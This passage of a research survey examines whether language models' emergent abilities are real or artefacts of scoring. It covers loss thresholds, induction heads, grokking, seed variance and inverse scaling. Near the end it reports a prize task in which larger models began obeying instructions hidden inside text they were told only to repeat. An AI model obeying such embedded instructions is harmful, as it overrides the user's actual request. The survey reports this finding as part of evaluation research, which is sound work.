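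Errors may also be unevenly spread. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes that most errors occur at a few key tokens, while the rest are nearly always right. It also suggests that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text, in which case long answers would be correct far more often than a uniform error rate implies.

The general argument still holds, because the relationship between whole-answer accuracy and token errors is strongly nonlinear whether or not the errors are independent. But calculating how steep a particular rise should be requires a formula that fits the data.

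We can check this roughly using GPT-3's accuracy on two-digit addition with fifty examples in the prompt. Under the simple formula, the negative logarithm of the accuracy equals the total loss on the answer, so we can undo the effect of all-or-nothing scoring by converting accuracy to loss. The accuracies of 2.0% at 125 million parameters, 11.9% at 6.7 billion and 55.5% at 13 billion correspond to losses of 3.9, 2.1 and 0.6. The curve still bends sharply after this correction, since a 54-fold increase in size cut the loss by less than half and the next doubling cut it by nearly three quarters.

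Part of that bend could come from how the model chooses each token. The formula assumes that the model draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. If the model instead always writes the most probable token, it starts getting a digit right as soon as the correct digit becomes more probable than any alternative, which adds a second threshold. A calculation from three scores can't separate that effect from a real change in the model, but it does show that compounding a smooth error rate over a few digits isn't enough to explain the most famous jump.

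Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern with much finer measurements. If the simple formula held, a plot of log(−log(success rate)) against the logarithm of the model size would be a straight line. It was straight on several tasks, but on others it bent downwards, meaning that improvement sped up as the models grew, which they call "accelerated emergence". They rejected the explanation, suggested by Schaeffer and colleagues' argument, that this happens because the tasks have several steps. They guess instead that different mechanisms inside the network take over at different sizes. The success rates rose smoothly throughout, so fine enough measurements show a steepening curve rather than a sudden jump.

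### Tests that stay at chance until the loss is low enough

All-or-nothing scoring of long answers cannot explain the jumps that Wei and colleagues saw on classification tasks, where a model picks from a list. Schaeffer and colleagues explained these jumps by noting that the multiple-choice grade is also a step function. This explanation holds only if the models were steadily getting better at telling right options from wrong ones before their scores rose.

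Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) checked this directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, all on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and with nearly the same design. For three of these models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, they used 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and saved a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens. Then they tested the copies on twelve benchmarks and plotted the scores against pre-training loss instead of model size.

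At a given loss, a small model trained on a lot of text did about as well as a large one trained on less. On eight benchmarks, including reading comprehension and general knowledge, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exams called C-Eval, the grade-school mathematics test GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, all the models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The 28 smaller training runs, none of which used more than 500 billion tokens, ended close to chance on all four.

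Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with continuous metrics. The probability that the models assigned to the correct option also began to rise only below the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, as Schaeffer and colleagues would have expected, but Du and colleagues argue that this early improvement isn't progress on the task.

With four options, the Brier score is the sum of the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. If the correct answers are evenly spread over the four letters, a model that is always certain of option A scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Neither model's answers depend on the question, so the second model's score is half as large only because it is less confident. Du and colleagues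 therefore count an improvement only when the score drops below 0.75, and on both tests this happened only after the loss had passed the threshold.

Du and colleagues also reexamined the LaMDA results that Schaeffer and colleagues had published. They suspect that those scores were divided by the number of options. If so, the guessing level on the four tasks would be 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16, only the largest model would beat it, and the smooth Brier curves would mostly show small models becoming less overconfident. This argument depends on a guess about how someone else processed the data, but even if the guess is wrong, a continuous score can improve before a model has learned anything about which answers are right. The probability of the correct answer can also rise without such learning if the wrong answers are becoming more probable too.

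This is the most serious challenge to the claim that metrics explain the jumps, but it has limits. Scores began to climb gradually at a loss of 2.2 rather than leaping, so the finding is better described as a delayed start. Du and colleagues also did not rescore GSM8K, which still gives marks only for the exact final answer, so all-or-nothing scoring could account for some of its flat stretch. On MMLU, even the continuous metrics use the model's probabilities for the four listed options, so they don't rule out problems with the multiple-choice format, which Zhao and colleagues blamed for the MMLU jumps they studied. That explanation would not apply to GSM8K, which has no answer options. Difficulty may be what the two tests have in common, as Du and colleagues suggest, but they did not test this.

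The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to the models, text and tokenizer that Du and colleagues used, so a developer cannot tell from another model's published loss whether that model has crossed the threshold. They add that further thresholds are not guaranteed at larger scales.

More recent studies have looked for abrupt changes within single training runs and have routinely checked continuous metrics. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes models that switch back and forth between ways of responding during training. The swings remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with the difference between the probabilities of right and wrong answers. However, the paper reports stable performance on ten common datasets, so the swings depend on the kind of test.

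*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) tested a model on pairs of sentences that differ in a point of grammar and measured, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probability the model assigned to the correct sentence. For most points of grammar, this margin grew during the same part of training as accuracy, while the overall training loss fell smoothly. The study followed one model through training rather than comparing models of different sizes, so it doesn't settle the original dispute. It does show that a late or abrupt improvement can still appear under a different metric. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), likewise concludes that metrics explain some of the reported cases but not all.

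### When only a complete answer is useful

Another reply accepts that some jumps come from strict scoring but holds that they still matter. Jason Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, points out that someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but it is still useless, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. For example, if every digit is a token, 37 and 98 are equally close to 38 by token edit distance, since each has one wrong digit.

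Boaz Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, compares a model to an athlete learning to jump over a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps steadily higher with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from near zero to near certainty over a short period. Schaeffer and colleagues would be right to say that the athlete improved gradually, but if the task is to clear the hurdle, the earlier progress made no practical difference.

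Barak thinks that many real tasks resemble the hurdle, especially reasoning tasks. A model that solves a problem in ten steps must get each one right, or at least notice its mistakes, because one error can make every later step wrong. A computer program with one wrong line may not run at all. For such tasks, the strict metric measures what people care about. Hu and colleagues similarly object that softer metrics cannot explain the sudden rise in the strict score, which is what interests them.

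The two sides are partly addressing different questions, since Schaeffer and colleagues explain where a jump comes from and Jason Wei defends its significance. If a model's programs go from almost never working to usually working between two releases, its users get a new ability, even if the error rate per token fell smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and that they know of no research on whether people's judgements have thresholds of this kind.

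### Explaining a jump and forecasting one

If strict scoring fully explained the sudden jumps, a developer could forecast an ability by measuring the loss on the correct answers in several small models, extending the curve to a larger model, and converting the result into an accuracy. Low scores in the small models would not matter, because the loss would contain information that the scores leave out.

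Schaeffer and colleagues predicted the shapes of curves, for example that accuracy would fall geometrically with the length of the answer, and found those shapes. They did not use smaller models' results to calculate a larger model's score before testing it. Jason Wei replied that he knew of no substantial evidence that anyone could predict exact-match or multiple-choice scores from smoother measures, and that a working method would be very significant. Hu and colleagues soon reported some success with models of up to 2.4 billion parameters.

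The first difficulty is that the loss on a particular task need not follow the smooth curve of the loss on all text. Du and colleagues stress that the two losses differ, since some documents are much easier to predict than others and a test question may resemble nothing in the training text. On three tasks in which LaMDA models had to write answers, Wei and colleagues saw an "elbow" in the loss at the same model size where the scores began to rise sharply. The elbow was most pronounced in a task that involves converting words to or from the phonetic alphabet. A forecaster who extended the earlier part of the loss curve would have missed the improvement, even with the most sensitive metric available.

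Schaeffer and colleagues mention a rival theory in which the power law itself breaks at certain points. They write that both this theory and the scoring explanation could be true, with some abilities appearing abruptly and others only seeming to.

Even if the loss on a task changes smoothly, predicting the score requires converting that loss into a score. This is simple in principle for a sum with one correct answer. But a program can be correct in many different ways, so the probability of one reference solution doesn't give the chance of success. Multiple-choice scores depend on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. Barak notes that for complicated tasks, nobody may know which simpler skills are involved until a model has succeeded. He concludes that a developer might predict the next model's loss precisely and still not know which tasks it will solve that a model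 trained with a tenth of the compute cannot.

Jason Wei makes a similar comparison with GPT-4. OpenAI could predict the model's loss on some evaluations from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, but Wei argues that other behaviour is unpredictable even from models trained with half the compute. He grants that scores might look continuous if researchers could train a model of every intermediate size. In practice, developers increase model size in large steps, so a rise that is gradual over a tenfold range of sizes can still surprise them.

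Schaeffer and colleagues recommend that forecasters use continuous metrics, or a great deal of test data if the metric has to be strict. This advice is sound, and more modest than some later claims. Stanford HAI's news article about the paper, *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), told readers that they need not worry about stumbling onto artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with the full range of human abilities). It quoted Schaeffer as saying that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The paper itself warns against reading it as a claim that large language models cannot have emergent abilities. Its GPT-3 experiments covered two kinds of arithmetic and four model sizes, which is far too little to support an assurance about systems that nobody had built.

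## Does anything change abruptly inside a model while it learns?

Researchers can look beyond test scores for sudden changes by saving copies of a network during training and examining how its internal calculations develop. Most of this work uses toy models, small networks that learn one artificial task, because tracing a network's calculations takes much manual work. These studies compare earlier and later stages of a single training run, whereas the 2022 list of emergent abilities came from comparing finished models of different sizes. An abrupt change during training need not produce a jump between a small finished model and a large one.

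### Heads that copy an earlier pattern

The best-documented sudden change in real language models is in how they handle repeated text. Most language models are transformers, networks whose layers contain "attention heads" that pass information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines "induction heads", which continue a repeated sequence the way it went last time. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes "sat" more probable.

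This takes two heads in different layers. The first adds to every token a record of the token before it, so "sat" is marked as following "cat". At the final "cat", the second head finds the token marked this way, "sat", and raises the probability that it comes next. The rule works even on random tokens, so the network isn't just recalling a phrase from its training text.

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage. In models with more than one layer, this drop stayed below 0.15 until the model had read about 2.5 billion tokens, reached about 0.4 by 5 billion, and then remained there. A drop of 0.4 means the typical probability of the right token is about 50% higher at the later position. Induction heads formed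 during that rise. The change was large enough to leave a bump in the overall loss curve, whereas the effect of learning a single skill such as arithmetic would be too small to see there.

Individual predictions changed as one would expect. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing the repeated name "Dursley" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

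Some evidence also suggests that the heads cause the improvement. When Olsson and colleagues altered the design so that one layer could do the work of two, in-context learning appeared in one-layer models, which otherwise barely develop it. In small models made only of attention heads, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The evidence for large models is only correlational, because the researchers ran no removal experiments on them and had as few as 15 saved copies per run. Those models may have learned at that point to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms at the same time.

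Toy models show abrupt changes more clearly. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a network had to label an item using labelled examples from earlier in its input. At first it chose at random between the two labels it had just seen. Then its loss dropped suddenly to almost zero as induction heads formed. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces a similar network to 19 adjustable quantities and finds that three of them make up the induction head. Training only those three produced nearly the same sudden drop in loss, slightly earlier.

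Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report a transition that the loss curve does not show. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare, letter by letter, and tracked how long its words were and how many were real. Several such measures shifted together early in training, when the model began writing coherent words instead of fragments. They regard these measures as continuous, but a word counts as correct only if every letter is right, so all-or-nothing scoring could explain part of the shift. The result also comes from a single tiny model.

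Induction heads form abruptly in real language models, but they can't explain the jumps in ability between GPT-3 models of different sizes. In the Anthropic study, models of very different sizes formed induction heads after training on about the same number of tokens. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so even the smallest version should have had induction heads long before training ended. Something else must explain why the 13-billion-parameter version could do many two-digit sums and the 6.7-billion-parameter version mostly could not.

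### Grokking

Some networks learn to solve new problems only long after they have learned to solve their training problems. Power, Burda and colleagues discovered this delay in small transformers with about 400,000 parameters (*Grokking*, 2022). The networks learned arithmetic modulo 97, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 97, so 60 + 50 gives 13. In one run, a network was trained on half of all possible division problems and got nearly all of those right within 1,000 training steps. On the other half, it improved very little until 100,000 steps and needed almost a million to get nearly all of them right.

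Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network was doing during the delay. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The finished network treats numbers as angles, like hours on a clock face. Adding two angles adds the numbers, and going past a full circle takes care of the remainder. To add a and b, the network gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

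score(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

Every cosine equals 1 at the right answer. With k = 1 alone, an answer that is off by one would score almost as high, at 0.998. The network used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2. When the researchers removed these five frequencies from the network's output, its performance fell to chance. Removing all the other frequencies slightly improved its performance.

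They then measured how well each saved copy did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did without them. For the first 1,400 passes through the training problems, the network memorised answers without using the five frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it gradually developed the angle method, though the ordinary loss stayed flat on both the training problems and new ones. The loss on new problems dropped suddenly only after that, while the memorised answers were fading.

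The likely cause is weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Memorising thousands of answers takes larger parameters than storing one rule, so weight decay favours the rule. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) treats this as a competition between two circuits (parts of the network that each carry out one calculation), one that memorises and one that generalises. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this theory correctly predicted two new effects: "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the rule loses it again, and "semi-grokking", in which the late improvement is only partial. The theory assumes that no other kinds of circuit matter, and its tests measure the strength of the two circuits only indirectly.

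Grokking may not always require weight decay. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without it or a similar constraint, but the million-step run by Power and colleagues didn't use weight decay. That run used a random batch of problems at each step, and the resulting noise may have had a similar effect.

Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic and language models. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it with images, text and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it even in linear regression, the standard method for fitting a straight line to data. The delay also depends on having little training data. With enough training problems, the networks that Nanda and colleagues studied improved on those and new problems at the same time, though still sharply. Large language models train on enormous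 amounts of text, so the sharp improvement is probably more relevant to them than the long delay.

Measuring this kind of hidden progress could let forecasters see an ability forming before any test detected it. But so far, researchers have had to understand the finished mechanism before they knew what to measure in the earlier copies. Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when the sudden drop will come, and that their measures apply only to small networks on this one task.

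### Many small jumps under a smooth curve

The smooth loss curve of a language model might seem to rule out sudden learning. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, argue that the curve could be the sum of many sudden steps. They propose that models learn separate skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, each of which a model either has or lacks. Models learn the most frequently useful ones first. The share of text that needs the k-th most common skill follows a power law:

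p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

The constant ζ(α+1) makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that the loss is b on text that needs a skill the model lacks, and a on text that needs a skill it has. After the model has learned n skills, its average loss is

L_n ≈ a + (b − a) / (α ζ(α+1)) × n^−α

For example, if α = 1, a = 0 and b = 1, the most common skill is needed in 61% of the text, the second in 15% and the third in 7%.

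| Skills learned | Average loss | Loss on text that needs skill 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.392 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.058 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.0060 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.00061 | 0 |

When the model learns skill 50, the loss on the relevant text drops from 1 to 0, but the average loss only drops from 0.0123 to 0.0120. If every skill takes a million parameters, a model with 49 million parameters lacks skill 50 and one with 50 million has it. The real curve is far flatter than this. Michaud and colleagues measured α at about 0.083 in a family of language models, so learning ten times as many skills would remove only about 17% of the loss that skills can remove.

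In this theory, models with the same loss have the same skills, which fits Du and colleagues' finding that scores depend more on loss than on size. The theory also suggests a way to forecast abilities. If a model needs 1,000 examples of a skill to learn it, and 0.024% of training examples require that skill (the share for skill 50), the model will learn it after about 4.1 million training examples. But the forecaster would have to know how often the skill helps to predict the training text, which is hard to measure when no existing model has the skill.

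Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea by training small networks on a toy problem with 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to compute whether three particular digits in a string of 100 ones and zeros included an odd number of ones. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law, so some were much more common than others. The networks learned each subtask suddenly, roughly from most to least common, while the average loss fell smoothly, so the theory held for data built to fit it.

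The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on each of about 10 million tokens in the Pythia models, which have between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters (excluding those that represent the vocabulary). On some tokens the loss dropped abruptly at one model size, but on most it fell gradually over several sizes. They suggest that predicting the tokens with gradual improvement requires many skills at once. This makes the theory hard to refute, because an abrupt drop can be explained by one skill and a gradual drop by many. They acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. The abrupt drops could also be noise, since there was only one training run per size.

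They also sorted 10,000 of the smallest model's predictions into groups by which parameters mattered for each. Many groups had a clear theme, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. The theory predicts that group size should fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of −1.08, and they measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. But a simulation with a lot of noise gave similar-looking curves, so the agreement is only weak evidence for the theory.

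### Skills that depend on one another

Michaud and colleagues treat skills as independent, though they think some may depend on others. They cite a theory by Arora and Goyal in which predicting a piece of text requires combining several skills from an underlying set. If a task needs five skills, the chance of having all five is the product of the chances of having each one, as with getting every token right in a five-token answer. Steady progress on the separate skills can therefore look like a sudden gain on the task.

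Combinations of skills also bear on whether a model can do things it hasn't seen in training. A thousand skills can form about 8 trillion different sets of five, about 27 times the number of tokens in GPT-3's training. A model that handled most of these sets could not have learned each one from its own examples.

Some accounts of emergence draw on percolation theory, the mathematics of how networks become connected. Adding links at random to a large network produces only small clusters at first, but once points have more than one link on average, a single giant cluster forms. The largest cluster contains a negligible share of the points at an average of 0.9 links, 18% at 1.1, 58% at 1.5 and 80% at 2. If the points are concepts and the links are relations between them, a model that learns relations at a steady rate could suddenly become able to connect most concepts. No single relation would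 be responsible for the jump. The threshold is a mathematical fact about random networks, but a language model's knowledge may not be connected in this way.

### Tasks that need a minimum number of layers

Some tasks may be impossible for a network with too few layers, however its answers are scored. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (Muşat, 2024) studies questions such as "a = 3. b = a. c = b. c = ?", which require the model to follow a chain of references. It proves that a chain of D steps needs at least log₃(2D) layers, which means at least 3 layers for 5 steps, 5 for 50 steps, and 7 for 500 steps. The proof assumes that one position in the text can draw on another only if the two already share some information, and that it then receives everything the other position holds. Under these assumptions, each layer can at most triple the number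 of tokens that a position has information about.

Muşat calls this a very strong argument against the view that emergent abilities are a mirage. It shows that a real threshold is possible, but it does not explain the reported jumps. The smallest GPT-3 model has 12 layers, which under the formula could be enough to follow a chain of more than 265,000 steps. Real networks need more layers than this minimum, partly because each position can hold a limited amount of information, but nobody has shown that depth limited the smaller models.

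In Muşat's experiments with toy transformers, the training examples mattered at least as much as depth. No network with one to eight layers learned even a three-step chain when trained to produce only the final answer. The networks learned when the training target also included every intermediate token, and longer chains required more layers. In one 24-layer network, an induction head formed abruptly after about 450 passes through the training data. More heads then formed one after another, each building on the earlier ones to reach one step further along the chain.

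Large language models solved chains of up to five steps almost perfectly, but Muşat tested only their accuracy, so we don't know whether they use the same mechanism. He asked them to answer without writing out any steps. A model that first writes down the value of each letter turns one long chain into several short ones and needs fewer layers, which may partly explain why chain-of-thought prompting helps.

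### One ability behind many

Lu and colleagues concluded that most supposed emergent abilities are not separate abilities, because without solved examples in the prompt, models rarely did much better than guessing. According to the resulting explanation, described in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025), larger models get predictably better at learning from examples in the prompt and, after instruction tuning, at following instructions. As these two general abilities improve, scores rise on many unrelated tests.

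This evidence comes from full language models, not toy ones. The explanation accounts for why scores improved on so many different tests within the same model families. It also fits the large gain that the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 made on two-digit addition when shown a single solved example.

But examples can't fully explain addition, since the largest GPT-3 got most two-digit sums right without any. A few solved sums can show a model what kind of answer to give, but they don't contain a general method for adding, so the model must have learned one in training. Even when a model does depend on examples, that doesn't explain why larger models make better use of them, or why improvement on a particular task is sometimes steep.

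Induction heads do not provide that missing explanation. Olsson and colleagues found that the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th token was about the same in small and large models. This doesn't contradict Lu and colleagues, because the drop is an average over ordinary text, and solving a new task from a few examples is a much more specific skill. Larger models also predict the 50th token better, so they may need further mechanisms to achieve the same drop from there.

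### When a jump counts as emergence

Krakauer and colleagues require a simpler internal description before they call an ability emergent. A jump in a score is not enough, and the change inside the model doesn't have to be abrupt. The requirement of a simpler description comes from the study of complex systems, where the description must still predict what the system will do. Fluid dynamics, for example, predicts how water flows without tracking any molecules.

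They list five conditions, some of which should hold before anyone calls a property emergent. The first two are that a new organisation with a simpler description arises from adding more components, or from a sudden transition. The third is that the system uses compressed internal representations, the fourth is that it discovers new basic elements for representing regularities, and the fifth is that what it learns on one task helps it with a different one. They apply the standard strictly to language models because training adjusts every parameter individually to fit a vast amount of human text. A trained model's impressive behaviour may just reflect what went into it, so the evidence for emergence has to come from inside the network.

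Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that the abilities are genuinely emergent because they come from many simple units working together and nobody can derive them from the behaviour of single units. He cites a finding that changing the starting value of one parameter by about one part in ten billion can affect a trained network as much as choosing new starting values for all of them. His standard is much easier to meet, and recognising cats in pictures already satisfies it, so we can't use it to identify which abilities of language models are special. Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, instead define intelligence as emergent if a model's performance approaches a definite limit as data, parameters and training steps grow without end, whether or not any score jumps along the way.

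Berti and colleagues turn the stricter standard into three testable questions: whether a simple circuit tracks the ability, whether changing that circuit changes the behaviour, and whether the circuit explains the behaviour without reference to the individual parameters. The toy network that adds modulo 113 does well on all three. Five frequencies describe its method, removing them destroys its performance, and a formula based on them accounts for 95% of the variation in its output. That simpler organisation developed gradually, and by this standard most of the emergence happened before the sudden improvement on new problems.

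Large language models may not have such simple descriptions. Krakauer and colleagues quote Anthropic researchers who studied how one of their own models works internally and were struck by "the massive complexity underlying the model's responses even in relatively simple contexts".

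## Can models of the same size differ, and can a larger one do worse?

A network's parameters start out random, and its training text is usually in a random order. Both depend on the random seed, a number that the developer sets before training. Two runs with different seeds produce different networks, even if the size, text and settings are identical. Because training is expensive, researchers usually train one model of each size and use its score to represent that size, so they rarely find out how much such networks differ.

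For each model size, Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers that differed only in their random seeds. On the tasks they chose, models of the same size often split into a group that had learned a general method and a group that had not. They argue that this split can produce the sudden jumps that other researchers attribute to scale.

### Two groups of runs at one size

In the addition task, the networks trained on examples of up to 35 digits and were tested on examples with 40. In the counting task, they received two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and had to write out every number from the first to the second. They trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and were tested on sequences of 60. Training continued until the networks had mastered the lengths they were trained on, so the test measured whether they could handle longer ones. Zhao and colleagues used 200 seeds per size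 for addition and 250 for counting. They made the networks larger either by adding layers or by widening each layer.

They then drew one curve per seed across the model sizes and calculated BIG-Bench's breakthroughness and linearity for each. Of the 250 curves on the counting task, seed 93 gave the sharpest jump and seed 205 the smoothest rise, even though the training data and settings were the same. The same seed gives unrelated starting parameters in networks of different sizes, so each curve is a series of independent draws.

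A gradual change can look like a jump. Suppose that a training run scores 95% if it learns the method and 5% if it doesn't, and that the chance of learning it rises steadily with model size.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a run succeeds | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| Average score over many runs | 32% | 45.5% | 59% |
| Most common score | 5% | 5% | 95% |

The average rises in a straight line, while the typical run fails at the medium size and succeeds at the large one. A researcher who trains one network of each size has a 42% chance of seeing a single jump from 5% to 95%, at either the medium or the large size. There is a 15% chance that all three networks fail and an 8% chance that all three succeed. In the remaining 35% of cases, a larger network fails where a smaller one succeeded.

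The addition results were similar. The most common score jumped at one size, but the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually, as did the average score of those runs. The exception was the step from two layers to three, where highly successful runs appeared abruptly. Zhao and colleagues take this to be the minimum capacity for the task. In the counting task, no single-layer network could handle the longer sequences, however wide it was. These thresholds seem real, but they occur at smaller sizes than the one at which most runs succeed, so someone who looked only at typical runs would overestimate them.

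All-or-nothing scoring could also split runs into two groups, so Zhao and colleagues tried a continuous measure. For each problem they took the highest loss on any token of the answer, because an average over forty digits would hide a single badly predicted one. The addition runs still formed two groups. In counting, the failing group was more spread out. One badly predicted token is enough to make the highest loss high, but this measure has no cutoff that could create a gap between the groups.

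### The same split in a language model

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues used the partly reset models from their MMLU experiment, mentioned earlier. These were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. For each mixture of news text and MMLU questions, they trained 80 copies (an appendix gives 20 for some of the larger model's mixtures), each with new random values in its last layers.

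When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the smaller model scored close to 0% on the test, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because they did not produce a valid answer. At 10%, the copies split into one group near zero and another at 25% or above. Above 20%, every copy scored about 25% or higher. The larger model's copies already did so at 10%, and they split into two groups in mixtures with fewer MMLU questions.

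The groups also appeared when the researchers measured loss on the MMLU questions instead of accuracy, and a statistical test showed that a single cluster was very unlikely to produce such a pattern (p < 0.001). The distribution of loss on the training text had a single smooth peak, so the copies could be nearly equal at predicting text and still fall into separate groups on MMLU.

This experiment is weaker evidence about large models than the toy experiments are about toy models. The copies shared nearly everything they had learned in pre-training, so the experiment can't show how much full training runs would differ. Both models are also tiny by current standards. The gap between the groups mostly reflects the answer format, and the continuous measure doesn't remove this effect, since a copy that gives all four letters a low probability will have a high loss however much it has learned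 about the subject.

A third experiment avoids the answer format and trains language models from scratch, though only on artificial English sentences. The models had to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question begins with "Does", but moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives "Doesn't". The training questions fitted both the correct rule and this one. The 80 runs with three layers clustered around 70% accuracy, while with six layers most runs got 100% and some got 0%. The larger models applied a rule consistently, but the seed influenced which rule they learned.

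### How much do full training runs vary?

Researchers have repeated full training runs of ordinary language models, but with far fewer seeds. Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Most runs trained similarly, but a few were outliers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much next-token probabilities differ between such runs. The runs became more alike early in training, then diverged sharply. Larger models slowly became more alike again late in training, but smaller ones never did. This suggests that, at least on average, a larger model's predictions depend less on the random seed, though runs agreed less on rare words than on common ones.

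Test scores vary more than these averages. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly across eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, even when every run read the data in the same order. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds gave average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 over a set of tasks. Their scores on a separate grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points. An extra training stage seemed to harm grammar slightly with one seed and help it with another.

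*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated only the last tenth of one model's training, on three different sets of text. The average score over ten tests stayed between 55.5 and 55.7, while the score on one test of common sense ranged from 63.1 to 64.8. An average over many tasks, like the loss, is steadier than the score on any single task.

None of this rules out the split that Zhao and colleagues found. If a fifth of all runs learn a skill, there is a 51% chance that three runs will all fail to learn it, and an 11% chance that even ten runs will. Most of the tests in these studies also aren't known for sudden jumps, so there was less reason to expect the runs to split into two groups.

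### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Some failures of larger models on tasks where smaller ones succeed may be bad luck, but others recur across model families. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, collected tasks on which scores fall as models grow (inverse scaling). It received 99 submissions and awarded prizes to 11. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) tested the winning tasks on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, trained with between about 10^18 and 10^23 operations. They also had people answer a sample of the questions to check that larger models weren't being marked down for correct answers. People agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time.

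| Proposed cause | Winning tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text outweighs the instruction | 4 | Asked to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", the model prefers "fonder" |
| The model imitates human mistakes | 1 | Told that anyone with a pet has a dog, and that John has no dog, it denies that John has no pet |
| An easier task resembles the real one | 4 | Asked what a beagle is not, it chooses "dog" |
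| Correct examples suggest a wrong rule | 2 | After examples in which every good bet wins, it approves a bad bet that happened to win |

The third cause explains how a more capable model can score below chance. On the question about beagles, a small model can't handle the format, so it guesses and gets about half of such questions right. A larger model has learned that a beagle is a dog but doesn't account for the "not", so it consistently answers wrong and scores lower than the small one.

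Some of these drops in score are weaker evidence than others that larger models are less able. In the task about John and his pets, small models scored near 100% and large ones near 0%, but the correct answer is always "yes", so a small model could score 100% by answering "yes" to everything. Contestants also searched for tasks on which larger models do worse, so the winning tasks can't show how common inverse scaling is. The organisers awarded none of the larger prizes, partly because no task demonstrated serious real-world consequences convincingly enough.

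### Curves that turn back up

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the same 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, which extended the range of training compute about fivefold. As the models grew, scores fell throughout on four tasks, rose throughout on one, and fell and then rose on the other six. The researchers suggest that medium-sized models do the easier task, while the largest models can ignore it and do the real task, but they did not test this explanation.

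A U-shaped curve can still end lower than it began. McKenzie and colleagues point out that on three of the six tasks with such curves, large PaLM models still scored below small ones. The later GPT-4 did well on several prize tasks, including one of the four on which PaLM's scores had kept falling. But when asked to change the ending of a famous phrase, it did worse than chance and worse than every GPT-3 model.

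Performance can also improve with scale and then worsen. One prize task gave models a sentence to repeat or capitalise and told them to ignore any instructions inside it. Models got better at this up to about 10^21 training operations, as they learned to follow the pattern of the examples. Beyond that they got worse, apparently because they had started to obey the instructions inside the sentence. Extending the early part of either kind of curve would have predicted the wrong direction of change for larger models.

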